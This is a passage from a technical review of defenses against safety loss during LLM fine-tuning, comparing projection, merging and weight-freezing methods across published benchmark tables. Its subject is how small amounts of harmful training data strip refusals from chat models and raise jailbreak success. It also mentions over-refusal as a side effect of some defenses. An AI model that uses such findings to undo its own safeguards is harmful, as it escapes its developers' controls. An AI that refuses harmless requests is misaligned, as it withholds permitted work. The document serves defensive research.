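| DangerousQA | 1.5% | 7.8% → 2.5% | 4.8% → 0.7% |

The CatQA row is the least convincing because the 100 questions used to make the safety vector came from that dataset, but the other three rows show similar improvements. The vector also works in other languages, though less well. On a Vietnamese version of CatQA, it reduced harmful answers from 53.6% to 27.4%, still far above the original model's 10.2%.

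RESTA reduced task performance only slightly. The LoRA model's math accuracy didn't change. The code model solved 24 of 164 problems, down from 26 before RESTA. The original model had solved 19, so RESTA removed two of the seven problems gained by fine-tuning. For the Chinese model, Bhardwaj and colleagues also varied the scale $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ approached 1, safety rose to about the original level and task performance changed little.

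The objection that the method works by shrinking the fine-tuning update is weaker against RESTA than against Safe LoRA. RESTA adds a safety vector, which brings the model closer to its original weights only if fine-tuning moved it far enough in the opposite direction. If the safety vector and the update are nearly perpendicular, their sum is longer than the update alone, so the restored model is farther from the original than the fine-tuned model was. Measuring the overlap between the two vectors would show whether RESTA shrinks the update.

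A harder objection is that training on 100 harmful answers also teaches the model to answer whatever it is asked, so reversing the vector might make it more reluctant in general. Scores on math and code wouldn't reveal this, because a model can solve equations and still refuse to explain how to kill a computer process. A good control would reverse a vector trained on 100 harmless answers. In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) treat excessive refusal as a problem in its own right and report reducing it by steering both weights and activations.

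### Adding only part of the safety vector

LSSF, from Zhou and colleagues, is an attempt to remove the unwanted component, the −0.5 in the example, before adding the vector. They build the safety vector much as in RESTA, from 500 harmful answers. They then run 128 harmful queries with refusals through the aligned model, find the directions along which each layer's outputs are largest, and project the safety vector onto them:

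$$\theta_{\text{restored}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha P\delta$$

SaLoRA keeps new task updates out of the same kind of directions in which LSSF adds the safety change, so the two methods are compatible.

LSSF uses an entropy rule to choose how many directions to keep. If $p_i$ is the share of the outputs' energy along direction $i$, that direction contributes $-p_i \log p_i$ to the entropy, and LSSF keeps the leading directions until they account for a share $\eta$ of the total. This gives weak directions more weight than their share of the energy. With energy shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first two directions hold 90% of the energy but only 71% of the entropy, so at $\eta = 0.9$ LSSF would keep all three. At this setting, two attention matrices in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B differ by more than 30 percentage points in the share of rank they keep, so at least one keeps over 30% of its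 rank and is "low-rank" only in a loose sense.

$P$ is also not always a true projector, because LSSF can give extra weight to the leading directions. The weight enters the formula twice, so a setting of 1.5 multiplies the top direction by 2.25.

The best evidence for LSSF comes from a test that doesn't involve repair. Zhou and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a jailbreak dataset to make it safer, then compared the whole weight change with its projected part.

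| Version | Jailbreak prompts refused | BBH (reasoning) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81% | 68.3 | 81.7 |
| Whole change added | 92% | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Projected part added | 92% | 68.5 | 81.9 |

Adding only the projected part of the weight change kept the whole gain in refusals with none of the damage, and LoRA training gave much the same result. The experiment lacks a comparison that adds the whole change at a smaller scale. If adding half of the change also made the model refuse 92% of the prompts and left its reasoning intact, the choice of directions would matter much less. Projecting onto a random subspace of equal rank would be another useful comparison.

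The repair results look even better, but they come from a more favorable test. After training on a question-classification task, Llama-3.1 refused only 4% of a standard set of harmful prompts. LSSF raised this to 100%, and task accuracy went from 63% to 64%. RESTA reached only 33% and cut accuracy to 25%. However, Zhou and colleagues ran RESTA at a scale of 1, twice what Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend. The fine-tuning data included 500 harmful answers from the same collection that supplied the safety vector. The vector was therefore close to a copy of the harmful training that LSSF had to reverse, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired damage from harmless data.

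Zhou and colleagues also offer a proof that the kept directions exclude changes that would harm general ability. But the proof assumes that such changes never appear among a layer's largest outputs, which is most of what has to be proved. This assumption could be wrong, because a layer's largest outputs during a refusal may simply reflect ordinary English.

### Merging only some layers

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use Safe LoRA's cosine test, with the fast matrix $C$, to decide which layers need repair. Where a layer fails the test, they don't project its update but mix it with one from a separate adapter, which they trained on harmful prompts with safe responses:

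$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$ and the vectors from the earlier example, the result is $0.7\,(2, -1) + 0.3\,(-0.5, 2) = (1.25, -0.1)$. Shrinking the task update contributes 0.3 of the improvement in safety, and adding the safe update contributes the other 0.6.

After training on GSM8K math problems, the four models gave the following shares of harmful answers on a benchmark called DirectHarm:

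| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0% | 27.8% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3% | 28.3% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2% | 22.1% | 19.4% | 10.1% |

SafeMERGE lost 0.4 points of math accuracy on Llama-2 and none on the other models. Three of the merged models were safer than the originals. Deleting the whole update would have returned the original model, so the extra safety must come from the safe adapter's training data. SafeMERGE is therefore a good way to add safety training, but the results give little evidence about whether the alignment matrix finds the right layers.

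The thresholds that worked best for SafeMERGE ranged from 0.65 for Qwen-2 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1, close to the 0.71 that an unrelated update would score against a random alignment matrix. The test may therefore sort layers mainly by a property of the alignment matrix rather than by anything in the new update.

Djuhera and colleagues compared the cosine test with a rule that picks layers by Euclidean distance. On Llama-3.1, that rule left 17.4% of answers harmful and cut math accuracy to 42.1%, well below the 73.8% the model scored before training on the math data. Combining a math update with a small safety update shouldn't lower accuracy that much, so something other than the choice of layers probably went wrong. Comparing the cosine test with merging an equal number of randomly chosen layers would be more informative.

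### LoRA safety updates and the original weights

RESTA, LSSF and SafeMERGE depend on a safety change that leaves other abilities intact. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, argue that LoRA produces such changes naturally. They trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 18.3% to 0.5%, while the MMLU score fell only from 54.5 to 53.5. Full fine-tuning on the same data stopped nearly all the jailbreaks but cut the MMLU score to 9.3, and the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests.

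To explain the difference, Mou and colleagues took the eight strongest input directions of each update $\Delta W$ and of the matching original matrix $W_0$. They computed all 64 cosines between the two sets and kept the largest. In the matrices where this value was highest, it was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA's updates were also larger than full fine-tuning's in most layers, which is good evidence that size alone doesn't determine how much damage an update does.

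However, a similarity below 0.1 is roughly what chance would give. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of around 0.016. The largest of 64 such values would be about 0.04, and the largest across about 200 matrices would be about 0.06. The high similarity after full fine-tuning is therefore the unusual result.

LoRA's initialization may explain this. The input directions of $BA$ are combinations of the rows of $A$, which start out random. If training moves $A$ only a little, the update's input directions stay close to random regardless of the training data. The data do seem to have some influence, since adapters trained on finance and code had higher similarity than the safety adapter and did more damage to general performance.

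The measurement also compares the update only with existing weights, not with updates from other tasks. Suppose $W_0$ responds mostly to the first coordinate of its input, and a safety update and a coding update both respond only to the second. Both updates are perpendicular to the main direction of $W_0$, but they use the same input direction, so training on code could overwrite the safety update. A safety update can therefore be nearly orthogonal to the original weights without being separable from later learning. It could also still interfere with existing abilities, because the measurement uses only eight of 4,096 directions, which leaves out most of what $W_0$ does.

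Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found the same practical advantage in models trained for long reasoning. A rank-1 adapter matched the safety of full fine-tuning while preserving most of the reasoning ability. Full fine-tuning spread the weight change over many more directions, giving it a stable rank (total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction) of about 40 to 100 in most layers.

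Their theory, for a linear model, bounds the damage to the old task by

$$C \cdot \frac{r - r_{\text{safety}}}{d}$$

plus a small remainder. Here $r$ is LoRA's rank, $r_{\text{safety}}$ is the rank that the safety task needs, $d$ is the stable rank of the old task, and $C$ sets the scale of the loss. Surplus rank does damage, and it does less when the old ability is spread over many directions. But the derivation begins by assuming that the inputs relevant to safety and those relevant to the old task lie in orthogonal subspaces, so it can't serve as evidence that they do. LoRA also gave a poor trade-off on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that following instructions is a lower-dimensional ability than reasoning and therefore easier to disturb.

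### Moving a behavior without isolating it

Emergent misalignment is a useful test of how specific a weight change is, because one update produces both the narrow behavior in the training data and a much broader one. Researchers have found a direction in activations that they can add or remove to control the broad behavior, but weights have received much less attention. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) measures how well the broad misalignment survives, compared with the narrow behavior, when merging dilutes an adapter. If the two fade at different rates, scaling the adapter down enough to remove one may leave much of the other.

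For refusal, the simplest form of merging already shows how little specificity a successful repair requires. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reduces safety loss without any safety data, by merging the fine-tuned model with the model it started from. If the merge is a weighted average, the result is

$$(1-\beta)\,\theta_0 + \beta\,(\theta_0 + \Delta\theta) = \theta_0 + \beta\,\Delta\theta$$

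which only shrinks the update. In terms of task vectors, it adds a reversed copy of everything the model learned from fine-tuning, including the task.

Djuhera and colleagues included this method among their baselines. On the math-trained Llama-2, it cut harmful answers from 27.8% to 9.5%, compared with 7.5% for RESTA. On both Qwen models it left slightly fewer harmful answers than RESTA, and it preserved more task performance than RESTA in all eight combinations of model and task. A reversed math update therefore reduced harmful answers about as well as a vector built to represent safety. A vector can change a behavior without being specific to it, so a successful repair is weak evidence that researchers have located safety in the weights.

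## Benchmark results for projection defenses

Averaging a fine-tuned model with its original already restores many refusals, so a projection defense is worth using only if it does better. In published tests, projection can restore refusals to their original level, sometimes with little loss on the new task. But the papers use different models, training data, harmful prompts, judges and settings for rival methods, so only results from the same test are worth comparing.

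### Training data with harmful examples

Hsu and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful prompts and scored attacks by checking responses for refusal phrases. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples with plain LoRA raised attack success to 95.76%. Projecting every adapted matrix brought it back to the original model's 3.03%. All the training data was harmful, so the projection had no useful learning to preserve.

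Llama-3-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern. Projection reduced attack success from 94.85% to 6.36%, close to the original 7.27%. Training had raised the model's conversation score from 5.18 to 5.85, but projection lowered it to 5.05, erasing the gain.

A more realistic test mixed the 100 harmful examples into 1,000 dialogues that the model had to summarize. The task score, Rouge-1, measures word overlap with a reference summary.

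| Version of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Rouge-1 | Harmfulness score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.0% | 1.06 | 3.03% |
| LoRA, dialogues only | 49.6% | 1.27 | 9.70% |
| LoRA, harmful examples mixed in | 50.7% | 2.63 | 45.45% |
| The same, plus ten safe answers | 50.2% | 1.32 | 10.30% |
| Safe LoRA | 49.8% | 1.30 | 8.79% |

This is Safe LoRA's best result, because it kept about 95% of the improvement in summaries. It projected seven matrices, about 11% of the total. But mixing ten safe answers into the training data worked almost as well, and the difference between 8.79% and 10.30% is five prompts.

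On Llama-3, Safe LoRA reduced attack success less, from 20.61% to 10.30%, with almost no change in the summaries. It also had to project about 35% of the matrices, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to Llama-3's weaker alignment. The ten safe answers did slightly better, at 8.48%. On Gemma, Safe LoRA reduced attack success from 93.33% to 32.42%, and Rouge-1 dropped by more than three points.

The runs also vary a lot. With 10% harmful data, the undefended Llama-2 model has an attack success rate of 45.45% in the main test but 18.18% in an appendix on larger harmful shares, although the two experiments are nominally the same. With 30% and 50% harmful data, Safe LoRA kept attack success near 10%, but only after Hsu and colleagues raised the number of projected matrices to 18 and 34, respectively. A developer who doesn't know how much of the data is harmful wouldn't know how many matrices to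 project.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 900 math problems and 100 harmful examples. They used a moderation classifier to count unsafe answers and ran Safe LoRA with 40 projected layers. Each cell below gives the share of unsafe answers, then math accuracy.

| Model | Original | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.4% / 13.8% | 56.0% / 23.8% | 36.0% / 23.6% | 3.6% / 28.0% |
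| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 4.8% / 49.0% | 30.0% / 66.4% | 10.4% / 50.4% | 3.2% / 65.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 2.0% / 77.2% | 50.0% / 69.8% | 6.0% / 77.0% | 2.8% / 70.2% |

When Safe LoRA removed most of the harm from fine-tuning, it also removed most of the change in accuracy. On Qwen, it removed most of the harm and 16 of the 17.4 points of accuracy that training had added. On Gemma, where training had made the model worse at math, it removed most of the harm and nearly all of that loss. On Llama-2, it preserved the accuracy, but more than a third of the answers were still unsafe. One would expect this from a method that either deletes most of an update or leaves most of it in place.

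GuardSpace behaved differently. Its Gemma model was almost as safe as the original but still had the lower math accuracy that training had caused. A defense that only shrank the update should have moved accuracy back toward 77%. (Mixing in safe answers was the better choice for Gemma, with 2.8% unsafe answers and 76.2% accuracy.)

GuardSpace's advantage in accuracy on Llama-2 probably has nothing to do with projection. Zhang and colleagues gave its adapters rank 128 and the plain LoRA adapters rank 8, and GuardSpace reached 28.6% accuracy even without the projector. The safety results are more convincing. As the harmful share rose from zero to 20%, GuardSpace's rate of unsafe answers stayed between 1.2% and 3.6%, while plain LoRA's rose from 8.8% to 60%. Plain LoRA's rate dipped to 34% at a share of 15%, which is another sign of noise. On two text-classification tasks, GuardSpace gave 1.2%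 and 2.4% unsafe answers, compared with 48.0% and 17.6% for plain LoRA, and was slightly more accurate on both.

One of GuardSpace's tests bears on the claim that a fixed projector protects a model only temporarily. Zhang and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples for eight passes and measured attack success after each pass. With the projector, attack success stayed near its starting level throughout. The training run was short, but long enough that attack success without the projector rose above 20% after six or seven passes.

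Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested CSULoRA by fine-tuning models on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 harmful examples. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, plain LoRA raised attack success from 2.69% to 60.58%, and CSULoRA lowered it to 1.73%. Plain LoRA also raised the instruction-following score from 73.6% to 83.0%, and CSULoRA kept about 60% of that gain. On Gemma-3-4B, CSULoRA cut attack success from 48.85% to 1.35% and scored 85.8% on instruction following, compared with 84.4% for plain LoRA.

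These results are very good, but they come from one training run per model. Attack success was judged by a pattern match for refusal phrases, and the tests didn't measure whether the corrected models refuse harmless requests. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues say CSULoRA needs no tuned threshold, which is true in the sense that they fix its two constants in advance. They report no results for other values, so it is hard to know how much performance depends on these constants.

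### Harmless training data

Fine-tuning on harmless data made this problem famous, but it is harder to study because the damage to safety is smaller and less consistent. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues added harmful examples because training on harmless data did not reliably weaken safety in their tests. Hsu and colleagues left out Llama-3's results on Alpaca because attack success had risen by only about three points.

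The Safe LoRA paper reports that, for Llama-2 trained on Alpaca, the method reduced attack success from 86.67% to 6.67% and raised the conversation score from 5.06 to 5.62. The 86.67% figure exaggerates the damage. The undefended model's average harmfulness score was only 2.25, so if its refusals all scored 1, the answers counted as successful attacks averaged about 2.4 out of 5. The same calculation for the dialogue test gives about 4.6. Many of the answers counted as attacks after Alpaca training were apparently fairly harmless but lacked a stock apology.

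The comparison with safe training data is also unfair in this test. Hsu and colleagues again added ten safe answers, this time to about 50,000 examples, and attack success stayed at 80%. They cite earlier work in which safe answers made up 3% of the data, which would be about 1,500 answers here.

Kim and colleagues studied only harmless data. Their method, WSR-Tune, combines activation directions like those in GuardSpace with the freezing of safety-critical weights. They run harmful prompts and refusals through the model and find perpendicular directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ that describe each layer's inputs, strongest first. With these directions as the columns of $U$, they rewrite the layer's weights as

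$$\widetilde W = WU$$

An entry of $\widetilde W$ measures how strongly one output responds to one of these directions. Kim and colleagues compute how steeply the loss on refusals changes with each entry, freeze the 10% of entries with the steepest change, and train the rest. Unlike Wei and colleagues' main score, this measure can be high for entries that are currently zero.

Freezing the entry for output $i$ and direction $u_j$ means that

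$$e_i^{\top}\,\Delta W\,u_j = 0$$

where $e_i$ picks out row $i$. Each row of the update therefore has its own projection. Suppose the two directions are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and two rows of an update are both $(3, 1)$. Removing the part along $(1, 1)$ from the first row leaves $(1, -1)$, as GuardSpace would. Removing the part along $(1, -1)$ from the second row leaves $(2, 2)$. GuardSpace has to remove the same directions from every row.

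The table shows average attack success over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, followed by accuracy on the new task. MATH is a set of harder math problems.

| Model and task | Full fine-tuning | WSR-Tune | Plain LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 20.8% / 41.2% | 6.9% / 39.0% | 25.9% / 36.2% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, GSM8K | 10.0% / 45.9% | 1.4% / 49.6% | 21.6% / 48.6% |
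| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 8.7% / 21.5% | 6.4% / 22.4% | 8.2% / 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 9.3% / 12.1% | 5.6% / 13.7% | 5.8% / 25.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 3.6% / 67.3% | 2.7% / 70.8% | 3.1% / 71.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, GSM8K | 5.4% / 69.8% | 5.0% / 70.8% | 12.9% / 70.7% |

WSR-Tune made a large difference on the two Llama-2 models and a small one elsewhere. Kim and colleagues say it has the best overall trade-off, but they compare it with full fine-tuning, which is a weak baseline for Llama-3.1. Plain LoRA was nearly as safe on that model and almost twice as accurate. The tables also omit the models' scores before fine-tuning, so readers can't tell how much of the remaining attack success fine-tuning caused. Llama-2-7B refused every plain request even after full fine-tuning and failed only on jailbreaks.

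The new coordinates in WSR-Tune may matter less than its name (for "weight space reparameterization") suggests. Freezing 10% of the ordinary weights, chosen by the same gradient rule, reduced Llama-2-7B's attack success from 20.8% to 9.2%, with 40.4% accuracy. Switching coordinates brought attack success down to 6.9% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. When Kim and colleagues changed the output coordinates, which adds no safety information, attack success was 8.2% or 8.4%, so much of the gap between 9.2% and 6.9% could be noise. The new coordinates helped more in another of their experiments, which started from a less robust version of Llama-2-7B. Freezing 10% of the ordinary weights left attack success at 34%, compared with 15% for WSR-Tune.

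The frozen entries aren't very specific to safety either. On held-out prompts, they covered 53% of the activation energy for safety examples and 36% for math problems. With ordinary weights, the shares were 32% and 29%. The new coordinates make the protection more selective, but it still covers a good deal of what the model uses for math.

The most surprising result is that freezing 1% of the entries worked as well as freezing 10%, at 6.8%. A random update would keep 99% of its energy with 1% of the entries frozen, so a smaller update is not the obvious explanation. But Kim and colleagues did not report a run that changes coordinates and freezes nothing. Their optimizer, a version of Adam, scales each coordinate separately, so changing coordinates affects training even when no entries are frozen. A run without freezing, and one that freezes a random 1% of entries, both in the new coordinates,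 would show whether the choice of entries is responsible.

Several other checks support the main result for Llama-2-7B. Scoring responses with a judge model instead of refusal keywords showed a similar drop in attack success, from 17.6% to 7.4%. Building the method from a different set of safety examples gave an attack success rate of 7.2%. Kim and colleagues also adapted the safety neurons and low-rank safety directions of Wei and colleagues into defenses, which left attack success at about 15%.

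### How well the results carry over

Other groups have rerun Safe LoRA more often than any other projection defense. The prompts and judges used to measure harm differ between rows in the table below, so harm scores can be compared only within a row.

| Test | Threshold | Harm, LoRA → Safe LoRA | Task score, LoRA → Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5 | 60.6% → 62.1% | 83.0% → 80.9% |
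| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B | 0.5 | 48.9% → 4.0% | 84.4% → 85.1% |
| Kim and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 0.3 | 25.9% → 8.3% | 36.2% → 31.1% |
| Kim and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B base, GSM8K | 0.3 | 47.5% → 10.3% | 57.2% → 48.4% |
| Kim and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat, news topics | 0.3 | 7.5% → 5.7% | 92.8% → 83.2% |
| Kim and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.3 | 3.1% → 3.2% | 71.2% → 73.7% |

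The same Safe LoRA threshold of 0.5 had no effect on Llama-3.2 but a very large effect on Gemma-3. Gemma-3's task score didn't fall, which suggests that Safe LoRA doesn't always work by deleting what the model has learned. In the news test, however, the model lost almost ten points of accuracy while gaining two points in safety.

No single threshold seems to work across setups. A threshold of 0.35 worked for Hsu and colleagues but did almost nothing for Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, while 0.3 had large effects for Kim and colleagues, who also adapted feed-forward matrices. SafeMERGE, which uses the same cosine, needed at least 0.65. A developer therefore has to try several thresholds and measure safety at each, so even a method that builds its subspace without data needs data for tuning.

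Safe LoRA and CSULoRA also depend on the base model's weights, so someone who has only the chat model would have to make a substitute. GuardSpace and WSR-Tune don't need the base model, but they need harmful prompts, and WSR-Tune also needs refusals paired with those prompts.

Results from a version of WSR-Tune for LoRA suggest that the loss of accuracy is avoidable. This version builds the adapter from the strongest components of the original weights, so that it contains weights worth freezing, and then freezes 30% of the entries in each factor. On the Llama-3.1 base model, it and Safe LoRA both had an attack success rate of about 10%, but its accuracy was 59.3%, compared with 48.4% for Safe LoRA. Its guarantee is weaker than the full method's because the update is a product of two factors and can still change in a protected direction when only some of their entries are frozen.

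SaLoRA has performed poorly outside its own paper. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their tables because it did worse than every other defense they tried. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that it lowered attack success from 60.6% to 40.6% on Llama-3.2 but raised it from 48.9% to 54.6% on Gemma-3. Kim and colleagues compared it with plain LoRA in eleven settings and found it less safe in nine. Its projector also shrinks the update the least of any method's. AlignGuard-LoRA did no better, with attack success at 71.5% on Llama-3.2 and 49.2% on Gemma-3.

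Reruns can also be unreliable, because researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own. When Zhang and colleagues ran AsFT on Llama-2-7B, it raised math accuracy from 23.8% to 26.0%. When Kim and colleagues ran it on the same task with a higher learning rate, accuracy was 19.7%, compared with 36.2% for plain LoRA. Kim and colleagues also describe SN-Tune as freezing safety neurons, but the published method trains them, so their poor results for SN-Tune may not apply to it.

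### Measuring safety together with capability

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that much of this confusion comes from arbitrary training settings. The papers on Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, for instance, differ in the layers they adapt, the rank, the learning rate, the number of epochs, the harmful questions and the judge. They say researchers should choose settings as a practitioner would, by how well the model performs the new task, and then measure the safety of the model someone would deploy.

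Researchers trained four Llama and Qwen models on four tasks with checkable answers, using four LoRA configurations over five epochs, and tested each version on 1,840 harmful prompts. Safety generally got worse in the first two epochs and then recovered, while accuracy kept rising. A defense that looks useful after one epoch may therefore be fixing damage that further training would have repaired. The researchers don't know why safety recovers.

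This comparison pairs the most accurate plain LoRA version with the most accurate Safe LoRA version for each model and task. Safe LoRA had a lower rate of harmful answers in 11 of 16 cases and lower accuracy in 11 of 16. It did well on GSM8K, where Llama-3.1-8B's harmful answers fell from 6.9% to 3.2% while its accuracy slipped from 68.5% to 67.8%, and both Qwen models became safer and more accurate. On science questions, Qwen3-8B got worse in both respects, with harmful answers rising from 5.7% to 9.7%. The two biggest improvements came from Qwen models trained on ARC, where one-letter answers had caused the judge to misrate plain LoRA.

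Vishnubhotla and colleagues also report the safest Safe LoRA version in each case, but not the safest plain LoRA version. This makes Safe LoRA look better than it should, because the lowest of many noisy scores will be low for any method. The safest version can also gain little accuracy from training. On GSM8K, the safest Llama-3.1-8B version had 2.5% harmful answers but only 49.7% accuracy, close to the 45.9% it had before training.

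### Comparing projection with a smaller update

None of these tests compares a projected update with an unprojected one scaled down to the same size. The closest substitute is the merging baseline in Djuhera and colleagues' tests of SafeMERGE. On the math-trained Llama-2, merging by averaging left slightly fewer harmful answers than Safe LoRA. The sizes of the two updates weren't matched, but the result provides no evidence that Safe LoRA's choice of directions helped.

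The safety basin is a good reason to expect scaling down the update to work well. If fine-tuning destroys safety abruptly but ability gradually, as random changes to the weights do, a moderately smaller update could restore refusals and keep most of what the model had learned. That could explain CSULoRA's results even if the alignment matrix plays no role, because CSULoRA shrinks most of the update by design. Testing the original updates scaled down to the sizes that CSULoRA leaves would show whether the matrix contributes.

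Safe LoRA changed only seven matrices in the dialogue experiment, so it might have worked because it picked the right ones. Deleting those seven updates would test whether the projection adds anything, and shrinking seven other updates by the same amount would test whether the choice of matrices matters.

GuardSpace and WSR-Tune act during training, so the first step is to measure the size of their final updates. GuardSpace's Gemma result and WSR-Tune's success with 1% of entries frozen both suggest that update size doesn't fully explain their results. Scaling the update is still the baseline that any of these methods needs to outperform. It requires no base model or safety subspace, and a developer already testing several thresholds could test several multipliers with the same prompts.

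## Tests against random subspaces

If a projection defense works only by shrinking updates, projecting onto a random subspace of the same size should work equally well. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*) made this comparison on five models. It found that the strongest directions of the alignment matrix make updates of every kind more effective, including harmful ones. This is good evidence against keeping updates inside the subspace those directions span, as Safe LoRA does, but much weaker evidence for the paper's broader conclusion that safety has no linear subspace of its own.

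### The subspaces and the controls

The study covers Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and three Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, Ponkshe and colleagues compute the alignment matrix $V$ and find the $k$ output directions with the largest singular values. With these directions as the columns of $U_k$, they either keep the part of an update inside the subspace or remove it:

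$$\text{keep: } U_kU_k^{\top}\Delta W \qquad\qquad \text{remove: } (I - U_kU_k^{\top})\Delta W$$

The tests vary $k$ from 1% to 99% of the matrix's smaller dimension. One control uses $k$ of $V$'s singular directions, chosen at random. The other uses $k$ directions from a matrix of random numbers, which contains no information about alignment.

The updates come from full fine-tuning of each chat model for one pass over the data. The useful dataset has 20,000 math problems, the harmful one has 4,000 unsafe answers, and a fifth of the mixed one is harmful. After projecting an update, the researchers add it back to the chat model. They then measure accuracy on GSM8K and harmfulness on AdvBench, a standard collection of about 500 harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini scores the harmfulness of the AdvBench answers from 1 to 5.

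The share of an update's energy inside the subspace grew in proportion to $k$. This share was about the same for alignment directions and random ones, and for harmful and useful updates. All three projections therefore leave updates of about equal size, which makes the controls fair. There was also no sign that harmful updates overlap more or less with the alignment directions than with random ones.

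The even spread may partly come from rounding. Ponkshe and colleagues loaded the models in bfloat16, a number format with two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart, while a typical Adam step at their learning rate is 0.00001. Unless the optimizer kept a more precise copy of the weights, rounding would have erased most steps except on weights close to zero. With any projector, an update scattered over those weights could give results much like those for noise.

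### Keeping the alignment directions

Harmful training raised Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41. Keeping only the part of that update in the top half of the alignment directions gave a score of 2.61, compared with 2.09 and 2.15 for the random controls. Doing the same with the useful update gave 26% math accuracy, compared with 25% for both controls.

The table shows how much of the full update's effect remained in each model at this setting. The random columns average the two controls.

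| Model | Math gain, alignment | Math gain, random | Harm increase, alignment | Harm increase, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52% | 41% | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29% | 7% | 44% | 25% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 23% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions are potent rather than safe, and that they amplify useful and harmful updates equally. The results for all five models fit the first claim. The second is less certain, because in most of the models the top directions' advantage over random ones was larger for harm than for math. The math figures are rough, though, because training added little accuracy in some cases. Qwen-2.5-7B gained only seven points, so a one-point change moves its share of that gain by 14 percentage points.

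Some of the control scores also look doubtful. For Llama-2-7B, each control has the same harmfulness scores at 1%, 25% and 50% in the harmful-data table as in the mixed-data table. Six matches to the second decimal are unlikely for models trained on different data, so one table may contain copied numbers. The larger Qwen models have several such matches too. Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B have none, and the top directions were more potent than the controls in both, so the main finding still holds. However, the reported size of the gap on Llama-2 may be wrong.

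In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the alignment directions behave like a somewhat larger random subspace. Keeping half of them gave 55% math accuracy with the useful update and a harmfulness score of 1.92 with the harmful one. Keeping a random three-quarters of the singular directions gave 56% and 1.92. This is a serious problem for any method that keeps the part of an update inside the alignment subspace, since a developer could get the same trade-off without knowing anything about alignment.

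The percentages overstate how much of an update each projection keeps. In Llama-2-7B, two of the feed-forward matrices in each layer are 11,008 × 4,096, so they have 11,008 output directions, but the published formula calculates $k$ as a share of 4,096. Keeping "half" the directions therefore preserves about 19% of a random update's energy in those matrices, and about 36% across the whole layer if the update is spread evenly. This would also explain why keeping 99% gave a harmfulness score of only 3.15, compared with 3.41 for the full update. The controls have the same shapes, so comparing against them is still fair.

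A chat model's alignment matrix contains much more than safety, so Ponkshe and colleagues also built subspaces from safety training alone, using Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. Keeping half the top directions again left more harm than the random controls did, though the Llama-2 scores were almost the same, at 3.70 against 3.66 and 3.68. But this safety training had little effect, lowering Llama-2's harmfulness only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the official chat model scores 1.74. A subspace derived from it therefore can't show much about how a well-trained model stores safety. The researchers report the same pattern for a Llama-3.2-1B model trained on 10,000 safety examples with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers.

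In the two smaller Qwen models, projection left scores on the MMLU knowledge test almost unchanged, and the models refused 3% to 6% of harmless requests. Neither a general loss of ability nor a tendency to refuse everything is therefore likely to explain the changes in harmfulness. Projecting ten layers of Qwen-2.5-1.5B one at a time also failed to separate safety from learning.

### Removing the alignment directions

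SaLoRA and GuardSpace remove directions instead of keeping them, so the removal test is more relevant to them. Ponkshe and colleagues removed the top alignment directions from updates trained on the mixed data. They report that harmfulness and math accuracy fell together, and that accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions. They conclude that filtering out harm this way always causes a proportional loss of usefulness.

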